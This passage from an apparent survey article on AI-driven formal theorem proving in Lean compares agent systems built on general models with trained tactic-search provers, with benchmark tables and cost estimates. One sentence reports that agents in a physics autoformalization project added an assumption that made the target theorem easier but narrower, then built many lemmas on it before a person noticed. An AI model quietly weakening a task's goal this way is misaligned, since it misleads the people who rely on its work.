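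The underlying model was general-purpose, not a specialised prover. According to Anthropic's announcement, it wrote about six billion tokens, and the finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof has 13 million lines, so the agents wrote about 460 tokens for each line of the final proof.

The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, helped build. It keeps a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, which grew to 29,500 intermediate theorems. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can find results that others have already proved. As in factorised search, agents work on independent statements in parallel and prove each one only once. However, the statements are whole lemmas that the agents planned, following Andrew Wiles's original proof, rather than goals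 that a tactic produced.

Smaller projects now use agents in the same way. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, had agents write a library of about 227,000 lines on a branch of quantum physics, with model costs of $20,206. Their main difficulty was getting the agents to prove the intended theorem. In one early version, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but much narrower, then built many lemmas on it before a person noticed.

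With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in one run per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for about $8 each and settled eight conjectures listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems in Lean. The table compares h1 with provers trained specifically for Lean. FATE-X has 100 problems in advanced algebra, and FC100-solved has 100 research conjectures with known solutions.

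| Benchmark | Prover trained for Lean | h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | h1 with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC100-solved | AlphaProof, 50 | 64 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78 |
| FATE-X | Leanstral 1.5, 34 | 43 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 90 |
| PutnamBench | AlphaProof, 56% | 89% | GPT-5.5, 99.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, solved 50 problems on FC100-solved, the same number as AlphaProof. Its spending limit was about 30 cents per problem.

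Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus still uses step-by-step proving, combining AlphaProof with general models. It solved Erdős problem 125, an open problem that h1 failed to solve in 16 attempts, all of which ended in Lean timeouts. The system has several other components, however, so the result doesn't show that AlphaProof made the difference.

### Putting an agent in charge of the search

One compromise keeps the search tree but replaces the critic and the scoring formula with a general model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tests this on 423 tasks in which a model has to write a program and prove it correct in Lean. A parent agent suggests strategies, and subagents try them.

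In his first version, each node of the tree is a partial proof, as in a tactic search. New subagents start from a partial proof chosen by the parent, which also gives them advice. In his final version, each node is the full history of a subagent's work, including its searches and Lean's error messages, and new subagents continue from one of those histories. The plain agent he used for comparison works in one continuous session. All three used GPT-5.4 with at most 50 model calls per task.

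| Method | All 423 tasks | Hardest 62 tasks, 20 calls | Hardest 62 tasks, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 95.0% | 32.3% | 87.1% |
| Tree of partial proofs | 67.8% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Tree of agent histories | 88.2% | 35.5% | 72.6% |

The tree of partial proofs did badly because subagents spent most of their turns looking up lemmas that earlier subagents had already found. They made 11.5 searches for every proof they submitted, compared with 5.3 for the plain agent. A proof state contains everything Lean needs to continue, but not what the model has learned about the problem, so an agent loses that knowledge when it jumps to another branch. A tactic generator that sees only the state doesn't have this problem.

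On the hardest tasks, the tree of histories led by only two tasks after 20 calls, and it used about a quarter fewer tokens. Yao thinks trees help when a task needs a choice between strategies and hurt when it needs long, uninterrupted work on one strategy. He tested two models from one company on one benchmark, so the results could differ with other models or benchmarks.

BFS-Prover-V2 uses a general model to plan and a trained generator to search for tactics. This combination gained nine points on MiniF2F. It is the best evidence here for a hybrid, although the general model may have contributed most of the gain.

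### Whether trained tactic generators are still worth building

Moalla and colleagues argue that provers should rely on general models with as little added structure as possible. They borrow the idea from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. In their experiments, a simple loop called h1 often matched systems with elaborate planning stages when both used the same model. Where h1 fell short, switching it to a newer model usually closed the gap. On a set of 23 graduate-level theorems, for example, MerLean led h1 by one problem when h1 used Claude Opus 4.7, but h1 led by three after switching to Opus 4.8.

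Requena and colleagues also argue that new versions of Lean and Mathlib can soon make specialised provers less useful, while a simple agent improves whenever someone swaps in a better model.

This evidence is strong on how well the systems perform but weaker on why. Most of the systems that Moalla and colleagues compare with h1 are also agents built on general models, and for the specially trained provers they use only published scores. They also acknowledge that general models may have seen some benchmark problems in training, which could make simple loops look better than they are. The 2026 olympiad problems are newer than the model that solved them, so this objection doesn't apply to that result.

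Kripner and Straka argue for using small models with search, because the benefits of factorised search, such as reusing proved goals, don't depend on model size. They also argue that general models had an easier start, since they could write proofs without special tools, while factorised search needed data and software that existed only inside a few companies. This may partly explain the weaker scores of open search-based provers.

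Reusing goals gives step-by-step provers an advantage over models that sample whole proofs independently. The advantage is smaller over Seed-Prover and the agents on Prove2Me, which reuse lemmas.

The other argument for small models is low cost, but a small model has to be much better than NanoProof before its size saves money. NanoProof solved half of MiniF2F in a final evaluation that took 11 hours on four accelerators, or about 11 accelerator-minutes per problem. At an assumed $2 an hour per accelerator, this comes to about 36 cents per problem, excluding the processors that run Lean. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved half of a much harder benchmark with a limit of about 30 cents per problem.

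Small generators make more sense for helping a person write a proof, because a user who wants one suggestion for the current goal has little need for an agent that works for minutes and returns a finished file. In *BFS-Prover-V2*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues offer a version of their 7-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop and suggests the next tactic inside the editor. They say whole-proof models are slower and tend to produce unnatural proofs with deeply nested `have` statements.

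### What a test at equal compute would need

Existing results can't settle whether small models with search can compete with large general models, because no experiment has compared the two designs using the same resources.

The simplest fair test would use the same open-weight model for both approaches. One copy would be trained as a tactic generator and run inside a factorised search, and the other would work as an agent without further training. This would update the Llemma experiment with a current model and settle the dispute about pretraining costs, since both approaches would share them. The cost of training the generator and building its data should still count against it, perhaps spread over the number of theorems people expect to prove with it.

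The budget should cover everything that runs, including Lean. Moalla and colleagues count only the cost of the language model, which is reasonable when comparing agents but would make a small generator look cheaper than it is, because Lean accounts for a much larger share of its total cost. The test should also report results at many budgets, because a single pass@k score could favour either design depending on the budget. Moalla and colleagues plot the number of problems solved against the spending limit per problem, and include failed attempts in the cost.

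A fair comparison of step-by-step provers with whole-proof models and agents would need to use the same Lean version, statements and final check for both groups. The problems should be newer than the models and hard enough that neither group solves nearly all of them, which rules out MiniF2F and PutnamBench.

The hardest requirement for a fair comparison is that both provers be good examples of their kind. The simple baseline used to evaluate Goedel-Architect, a planning system, solved 54.5% of 200 PutnamBench problems in 32 attempts. With the same model, h1 later solved 89.0% of the full benchmark in one attempt. A comparison would favor tactic search if the agent were weak, and agents if the tactic generator had 1 billion parameters. NanoProof's code and data are public, so a group with more computing power could now use them to train a stronger generator.
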